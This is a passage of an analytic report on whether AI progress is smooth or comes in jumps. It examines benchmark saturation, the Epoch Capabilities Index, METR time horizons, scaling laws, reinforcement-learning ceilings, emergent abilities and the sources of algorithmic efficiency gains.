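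Another problem is that a benchmark stops producing records once it reaches its floor, so it drops out of the data just when it would show saturation. The slope therefore describes how gains shrink while they continue, but it is little help in predicting when they will stop.

### Flat stretches and short lives

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes several patterns in how the best scores on computer vision and language processing benchmarks changed over time. The best score on ImageNet rose steadily. On UCF101, a test of recognising actions in videos, the best score rose at first and then stopped improving for a long time. On PROTEINS, a test of classifying protein structures, the best score stayed flat and then improved in a burst.

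During the years when results on PROTEINS were flat, they gave much the same evidence of saturation as the results on UCF101. A plateau shows that current attempts are failing to improve results, but not whether the task has a limit or the next method will do better.

Benchmarks now tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) charts the best score to date on each major benchmark from 2020 to 2025 and finds that these records passed 90% at different times. A record score can never fall, so the useful information is how fast each one rose.

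A field can keep advancing after a benchmark saturates. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where a test can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. In its sample of 60 benchmarks, age and scale strongly predicted saturation, while keeping the test questions private made little difference. Privacy would probably have made more difference if leaked questions were the main reason for high scores.

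### Adding up thousands of benchmarks

When scores on individual tests approach their maximum, researchers can still track progress by combining the tests. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) built an index from 8,858 task-dataset pairs. The index rises when someone improves a record or introduces a new benchmark. It doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, even though the tests it contains have maximum scores.

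Douglas and Verstyuk tried to explain this growth with a standard economic formula,

*Y* = *A* · *K*^0.2 · *L*^0.8,

where *Y* is research output, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is their productivity. They did not choose the exponents to fit AI progress. The exponents come from American statistics on research companies, where pay accounts for about 80% of the value the companies add.

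Under this formula, doubling the compute raises output by only 15%. Compute has doubled about every two years, so output would take ten years to double if nothing else changed. AI papers and patents did double about every ten years, but the benchmark index grew three or four times as fast. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI took a growing share of all computing power. As a rough sign of this, they compare the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with American investment in computer equipment. It rose from 3% of that investment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

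In this account, each extra unit of compute produces less progress than the one before, but progress over time is still exponential because compute grows so fast. However, the index is an imperfect measure of capability. It rises when researchers publish new benchmarks more often, even if no system has improved.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's Capabilities Index instead treats benchmarks like exams of different difficulty. A model with ability *θ* should score about *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) on a benchmark with difficulty *b*, where *σ* is the logistic function and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score about 50%. Epoch estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark,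 as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards.

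Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used standard criteria that penalise the extra complexity. The two-line fit still scored better, both on the original data and in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resampled versions, depending on the criterion. The size and date of the break are much less certain. The 90% interval for the new rate is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch did not test a smooth exponential curve in that analysis. When it introduced the method behind the index, it noted that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

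The units are debatable too. An essay called *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The intervals depend on the assumptions behind the scale. Stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale could make the acceleration look larger or disappear, but it would not change the order of the models. The index is therefore a better guide to which model is ahead than to how much progress has sped up.

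### A bend or a step

If reasoning models caused the break, its date is odd, because the whole 90% interval falls before OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. A likely explanation is that the two lines have to meet. If the index jumped that September, a line without a gap would have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch dropped that requirement and compared eight curves, including straight lines, exponentials and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given day, used it to predict later results, then moved the day forward and repeated the process. It did this for four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

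On the first three measures, fitting two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions six months ahead. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on. The other three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easier to apply. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

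Even if the timing is right, it does not identify the cause. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and devoting more compute to each answer, so a chart of scores cannot separate the effects of these changes.

In data to September 2026, Epoch found that the record score for reasoning models had risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for other models. When reasoning models appeared, their line was about 4.7 points above the line for other models, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was about 16 months ahead of the slower line. Reasoning models therefore look much more like a trend break than a jump of ten years' progress.

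A pause in the index doesn't necessarily mean that progress is levelling off. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model in February 2024 scored only 126.5, but the index then rose by 16 points before the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model released by mid-August beat it. This is little evidence of a slowdown, since the pause after GPT-4 was much longer. If the trend continues, the next record-setting model should score about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176.

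### Shrinking gains on MMLU

El Louadi draws the opposite conclusion from MMLU scores over some of the same years. El Louadi sees diminishing returns because the yearly gain in points shrank while spending on research and development rose almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025.

The 100% limit on scores could explain most of the shrinkage in gains. If the 16.1-point gain of 2021 started from 44% and the 3.6-point gain of 2025 from 92%, the two would be almost identical in log-odds, at 0.65 and 0.64.

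Growth in the Epoch index, which includes harder tests, sped up while MMLU gains were shrinking. The spending figures cover research and development in general, not just work on MMLU, and developers had less reason to work on a test where their models already scored near the maximum.

Part of El Louadi's conclusion may still be right. The annual gain on the Epoch index roughly doubled, while spending grew almost fivefold. Returns to spending may therefore have diminished, with less progress per dollar, even as progress per year rose. This comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly and the units of the index are partly a matter of convention.

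El Louadi also presents a chart in which error falls smoothly from 2012 to 2025. He derived the line by combining growth in training compute with a scaling law, so it would be smooth regardless of how the models actually performed. The chart is therefore not evidence against a jump.

### When METR's tasks ran out

Time horizons have no ceiling, but METR still needs tasks long enough to challenge the best models, and the estimates depend on which tasks it uses. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. This raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

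The uncertainty increases as models master the hardest tasks. Lee (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months before, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's rate. The data could not distinguish a jump of a year's progress from no jump, and Lee concludes that the apparent sharp acceleration may have been real or a statistical artefact.

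By April 2026, the longest time-horizon estimate was about 17 hours, according to the data-visualisation group Globaia, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours less reliable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR sometimes skips models or measures them late because its capacity is limited, so a missing or delayed point on the chart doesn't mean that progress has stalled.

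These limits make it hard to check a prediction in the essay *METR Time Horizons*. The essay estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their compute. This would be a case of a newly explored method bringing quick gains and then diminishing returns. The horizon measurements became unreliable around the time the slowdown was due to begin. The Epoch index showed no clear slowdown by September 2026, but that was still early.

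A more basic objection is that the tasks in METR's suite are unlike most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the results. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter tasks in real research. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

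Naam's evidence covers only a few months and includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which had not published comparable data. Staff may also give better systems harder and vaguer work, which would make improvement look slower than it was. Still, his argument fits Epoch's finding that progress sped up mainly where answers are easy to check. A jump on these charts may be smaller or come later in ordinary work.

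### Anthropic's unreleased models

Public benchmarks also leave out models that companies have built but not released. METR examined some of these at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

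Whether the data show a single jump or a change in the rate of progress depends on the unreleased models, which outsiders normally have no data on. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the data show a faster rate when internal models are included.

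METR also tried to identify the cause, which benchmark records alone don't reveal. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not responsible. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called that number very uncertain. If that is right, progress sped up relative to time and compute, but it may still have been proportional to research effort, counting the work done by AI.

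Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, some of the acceleration is a return to a normal pace.

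METR saw no sign that a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the following year. But its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

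## What training experiments show about smooth and abrupt gains

Benchmark records seldom show why a system improved, because developers usually change the compute, data and method together. In a training experiment, researchers can change one and hold the others fixed.

### Diminishing returns within one method

The simplest experiments train the same kind of model at many sizes and measure its *loss*. A language model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the next token (a word or part of a word) that actually appears in a text. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the standard formula,

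*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* · *N*^(−*α*) + *B* · *D*^(−*β*),

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text and *E* is the irreducible loss. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Making the best choice at every budget reduces this to the familiar scaling law in compute alone, with the exponent *b* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*).

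In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated an exponent close to 0.05. At that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of the reducible loss (the part above *E*), so each halving of that loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute.

The exponent depends partly on how much of the loss researchers count as irreducible. The scaling law for GPT-3 had no irreducible term and an exponent of 0.048. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included an irreducible term in their 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, and their law has an exponent of about 0.154. Under this law, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and it takes about 90 times the compute to halve it. A training run of 10^22 operations reaches a loss of about 2.14, and a run a hundred times larger reaches 1.91. The total loss falls by 11%, and the reducible part roughly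 halves, from 0.45 to 0.22.

Growing compute budgets can offset these diminishing returns. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. While that growth continues, the Chinchilla exponent implies that the remaining reducible loss falls by about 20% each year.

Lu argues that as the curve flattens, each further improvement takes more resources, and that developers can sustain progress only if chips, software and algorithms repeatedly become more efficient. In Lu's model, a developer puts the same amount of electricity into a training effort every year. With an exponent of 0.063, ten more years would remove about 14% of the reducible loss if efficiency stayed the same, and about 25% if it doubled every two years.

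### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model to connect loss with usefulness. Suppose a task requires *T* correct tokens in a row and mistakes are independent. If the reducible loss per token is *ℓ*, the chance of getting each token right is about e^(−*ℓ*), and the chance of completing the task is e^(−*ℓT*).

| Reducible loss per token | Success on a 100-token task | Length of task completed half the time |
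|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14% | 35 tokens |
| 0.01 | 37% | 69 tokens |
| 0.005 | 61% | 139 tokens |
| 0.001 | 90% | 693 tokens |

A fall in loss from 0.02 to 0.001 would be barely visible on a chart of total loss, but it turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Each halving of that loss also doubles the length of task the system can complete in half of its attempts.

This model explains why task length could grow exponentially, but not why it has grown so fast. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the exponent is 0.154, task length should double about every three years, but METR's time horizon has doubled every seven months or faster. Better training methods could explain some of the difference. The model also underestimates success on long tasks, because a system that notices its mistakes can correct them and continue.

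Fogelson and colleagues also compare two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as accuracy on a fixed test, but it can persist or widen on a measure with no maximum, such as the time horizon, even if both measures describe the same models. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. More compute therefore no longer improves a program's results against people, though it could still improve its results against other programs.

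### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Researchers usually measure reinforcement learning by the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how that share grows with compute. They fitted the curve

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*),

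where *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain and *B* is the steepness.

With *B* set to 1 for illustration, a tenth of *C*_mid yields 9% of the possible gain, *C*_mid yields 50%, ten times *C*_mid yields 91%, and a hundred times yields 99%. On a logarithmic compute axis, progress is slow, then fast, then slow again. On a linear axis, from the start, each additional GPU-hour adds less than the one before. The same training run can therefore appear to accelerate sharply on one chart and show only diminishing returns on the other.

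The ceiling depends on the details of the method. In one comparison, doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling on mathematics problems from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula that turns successes and failures into updates also raised it substantially. Most other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones.

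A plateau under one method is weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general has reached a limit. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling with their best method, ScaleRL, which they built entirely from existing techniques.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run closely matched the run's later progress, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But the prediction was for a fixed model and problems similar to those in training, and it required a long initial run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that shorter runs were not enough to determine the curve's ceiling. It also notes that the curve is shallow near both ends, so slow progress may mean that a method is nearly exhausted or that it has hardly begun to work.

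Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it started from a low base. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of the compute it had used for pre-training. It could have multiplied that about 27 times before reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training. Further growth would then have required a much larger total budget. This supports the prediction that growth in time horizons will soon slow, though a better method could postpone the slowdown.

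It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems than the original on its first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the share solved on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

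Cheng and colleagues also compared the Qwen model's strategies before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy was new, since the original model might have used it once in a hundred attempts.

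Their explanation is that training shifts probability between strategies the model already has. This is closer to what March called exploitation than to exploration, but it can still produce a large gain if the right strategy was previously rare. Shifting probability this way also makes results harder to predict in subjects other than the one used for training. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of their fitted curves varied with the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

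### Spending more compute on each answer

Developers can also let a finished model make more attempts or reason for longer. When a model tries the same problems repeatedly and a checker recognises correct answers, the share solved within *k* attempts often follows

log(share solved) ≈ *a* · *k*^*b*,

where *a* and *b* are negative. For example, with *a* at −1 and *b* at −0.5, one attempt solves 37% of problems, four solve 61%, 100 solve 90% and 10,000 solve 99%. The approach to 100% forces some of this slowdown, but returns can also diminish on measures with no maximum. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence of sharply diminishing returns when METR's time horizon is plotted against inference compute, the compute used to run a model.

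Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a similar result from METR. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers had already worked to optimise. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1% speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve came from a single run, so another agent could stall at a quite different level of spending.

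### Emergent abilities

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can seem to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues drew attention to this in 2022 and called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3's abrupt improvement at two-digit sums is an example. If each ability requires a certain model size, a smooth scaling law may not predict what the next model will be able to do.

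Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are right:

| Tokens correct | Full answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per token improves from 50% to 80%, the test score rises only from near zero to 11%. The next 15 percentage points of accuracy raise it to 60%. A measure that gives partial credit would show the improvement much earlier.

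The sudden rise can still matter to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to most of them. The objection is to the claim that nobody could have predicted the rise. A researcher who tracked each digit separately might have predicted it, if they knew which ability to track.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found another way that gradual change can look like a jump. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. Models of the same size differed only in their *random seed*, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer sums and one of models that had not.

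As the models grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they would tend to see the jump and miss the gradual change.

This can happen easily. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. If researchers train one model of each size, there is a 57% chance that they will see a single clean switch from failure to success, and luck will determine where it occurs.

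Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and two clusters remained. The scoring rule alone therefore did not cause the clusters, which counts against the idea that a better metric would make every jump disappear.

Some of the thresholds were real, though. Success first appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied the number of layers, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the number of heads. But the smallest size at which any model could learn the task was well below the size at which most models did, so a chart with one model per size would tend to overestimate the size required.

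They saw the same clustering in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of the model 80 times and retrained it on news articles mixed with questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, some stayed near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher. A model three times as large did so consistently when MMLU made up only 10% of the data.

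These experiments used small or partly reset models because training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much. The results suggest that a jump between two individual models is weak evidence of a fixed threshold between their sizes, but they can't show how many of the jumps in frontier models depend on luck.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

It is also uncertain how much of the progress from better methods comes in jumps. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months on average. Thousands of small improvements, a few large ones or a mixture could produce such a trend.

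In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the improvements responsible for algorithmic progress. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time. They replaced modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

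| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for updating parameters, instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| "Rotary" encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling signals | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the size of updates | under 1.05 |

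Multiplying the estimated gains from individual changes, including the switch from an LSTM to an early transformer, gave a predicted combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. For the changes made to transformers since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work best together, so removing one from a modern model may do more harm than leaving it out of an older design did. This is some evidence that the landscape of methods is rugged, but the experiments covered only a few components.

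Gundlach and colleagues also estimated gains from improvements that were hard to test at this scale. They took a gain of about 2 times from other studies for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. They allowed up to 3 times for better data and about 1.6 times for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured gain of 7.9 times gives a total of about 76 times, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

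Scale-dependent innovations could account for most of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each architecture, with exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM, so the transformer's compute advantage grows about 18-fold with each halving.

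The experiments covered only part of that range. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times. Reverting the transformer's newer components to their 2017 versions barely changed its scaling exponent, so those improvements helped about equally at every size tested.

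The other scale-dependent innovation was a change in how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most additional compute on larger models. With 100 times the compute, a developer would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla study recommended increasing both about equally, roughly tenfold each. Following the older advice becomes more inefficient at larger scales.

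Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the gain from each source at a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller refinements and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. For example, two tenfold improvements each account for half of the combined hundredfold gain.

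Two innovations therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is still 6.5 times larger than the reconstructed total. Better data and many small untested improvements may account for the difference. The 22,000-fold figure may also be too high, since a later analysis argued that correcting a bias in the original estimate could reduce it about tenfold.

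### How a smooth trend can hide large steps

Suppose researchers invent only one new method, and its advantage over the old one grows with compute. If they used more compute every year, a comparison with the old method would show efficiency improving every year, and the trend would look like a steady flow of inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate of efficiency gains depends on the baseline. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with growing compute. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

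This also explains why the transformer could contribute so much without causing a huge jump in 2017. At the average rate of 2.83-fold a year, a 77-fold advantage would equal about four years of progress, too few for a substantial discontinuity. Further gains came as training runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms comes more in jumps than smooth trends suggest, and that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures. Two innovations are little evidence for that forecast, and only one of them, the transformer, is plausibly a new region. The other, a better balance between model size and data, refined a known direction.

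### Why a better method can look ordinary in small tests

Gains that grow with scale are hard to recognise early. In the smallest comparison, the entire change from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with a gain in the hundreds at larger scales. A method could even do worse than its rival in small tests and better in large ones. If we extend the two fitted scaling laws backwards, they cross at around 10^13 operations, and below that point the LSTM would be ahead. However, the laws may not hold so far below the range of the fits.

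The neglected approach in the two-region example looked worse because researchers had tried few ideas in it. Here, the better method would look worse even with perfect tuning, because its advantage appears only with more compute.

Testing a method at several model sizes can show whether its loss falls faster than another method's as models grow. If so, it may be worth pursuing even if it currently scores worse. Such tests can take little compute, as Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older GPUs. Khatri and colleagues estimated each reinforcement-learning method's performance ceiling from early training instead of choosing the method with the best score so far.

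But trends from small experiments can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the wrong balance between model size and data, partly because their models were small. They also left some parameters out of their count and used a fixed warm-up period, the initial stretch of training in which updates gradually become larger. The error became expensive only when developers applied the advice to much larger models.

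### How far the extrapolation can go

Gundlach and colleagues' transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs had about 20 million. Their fitted scaling laws start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times larger, so small errors in the exponents have large effects. With the curves anchored at 10^16 operations, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 35,900 if the true difference between the exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller than measured. The two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gain across that range, so their importance is more certain than the total.

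The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers while few studied how to scale LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap or change the LSTM's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues looked for good settings at several sizes, but nobody has made a comparable effort with very large LSTMs.

They also did not run their own experiments on data quality, which some researchers consider the main source of progress in algorithms. In one study they cite, a carefully filtered dataset reportedly gave a tenfold efficiency gain, though most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch researchers estimate that the benefit of those models is equivalent to about ten times the pre-training compute, but the models cost much more to run when answering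 questions.

Results at a fixed target suggest that refinement may matter more than the reconstruction implies. Cunningham and colleagues report that progress in algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain this reduction. The factor of 700 is hard to compare with Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2.6 for smaller refinements, because it covers later years and may include better data. People working towards one target may also find shortcuts that would help less with other targets.

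### Did growing compute shape the methods?

The experiments suggest that progress in algorithms would slow if compute stopped growing, because the largest gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, while raising *T* to 100 increases capability to 10,000. With fixed compute, better algorithms would soon stop helping.

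However, they also offer another explanation for the past pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because compute was growing. With little compute, they would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might instead have found better ways to use small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

On this view, a long-term limit on compute would change the direction of research without necessarily ending progress. We cannot tell from the history of language models whether that is right, because compute grew throughout the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Their experiments compare existing methods, so they do not show what researchers might have found if budgets had stayed the same.

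## Whether researchers and AI systems still explore new approaches

If a jump requires someone to try a neglected approach, its likelihood depends on how researchers divide their effort among approaches. A field can grow quickly while most of its members refine the same method. AI systems now do some of the research, and they could widen the range of approaches being tried or narrow it further.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

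The best-known evidence of diminishing returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace came to require about 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity in chips fell by the same factor. In the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years.

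Economists still dispute this finding. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) list several objections, including that the measurements are flawed and that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. They note that others have criticized these objections.

Bloom's measure can also make a healthy field look unproductive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency and research effort, which includes staff and computing power for experiments, both triple every year in AI. Research productivity would fall by two thirds a year by Bloom's measure, but each doubling of effort would still come with a doubling of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort the *return to research*, which is 1 in this case.

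The falling productivity would matter if effort stopped growing. In the simplest model with a return of 1, a fixed amount of effort raises efficiency by the same absolute amount each year. Efficiency that had been tripling each year would rise about 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

The return itself is uncertain, because estimates of efficiency growth vary so much:

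| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training in general | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues also cite work on software and AI algorithms, including a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. It suggests that progress doesn't accelerate with a fixed amount of effort, because past discoveries don't make new ones easy enough to find. Adding researchers has limits too, because progress depends partly on how much research effort a field can use at once, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out.

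All of these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so a thousand people tuning transformers count the same as a thousand people each trying a different approach.

### Where attention went after the transformer

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers spread their attention across 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They argue that a breakthrough can attract so many researchers that it uses up the variety of ideas the next breakthrough would come from.

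Researchers took the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally those keywords occurred each year. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all occurrences. It stayed flat until 2017, when the transformer appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. More papers can make word counts more unequal, but the field had also grown before 2017 without any such rise.

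AI's share of papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues also labelled authors in each active year as working mainly on AI, systems or theory, and 54% of the 918,862 changes of label since 1990 ended in AI. The net shift may be small, because up to half of all changes could have ended in AI even if equal numbers of people had moved in and out. At most 46% of the changes were moves out of AI, so the field gained at least eight people for every 100 changes. The AI category also includes fuzzy logic, image encryption and QR codes, so a move into AI isn't always a move towards transformers.

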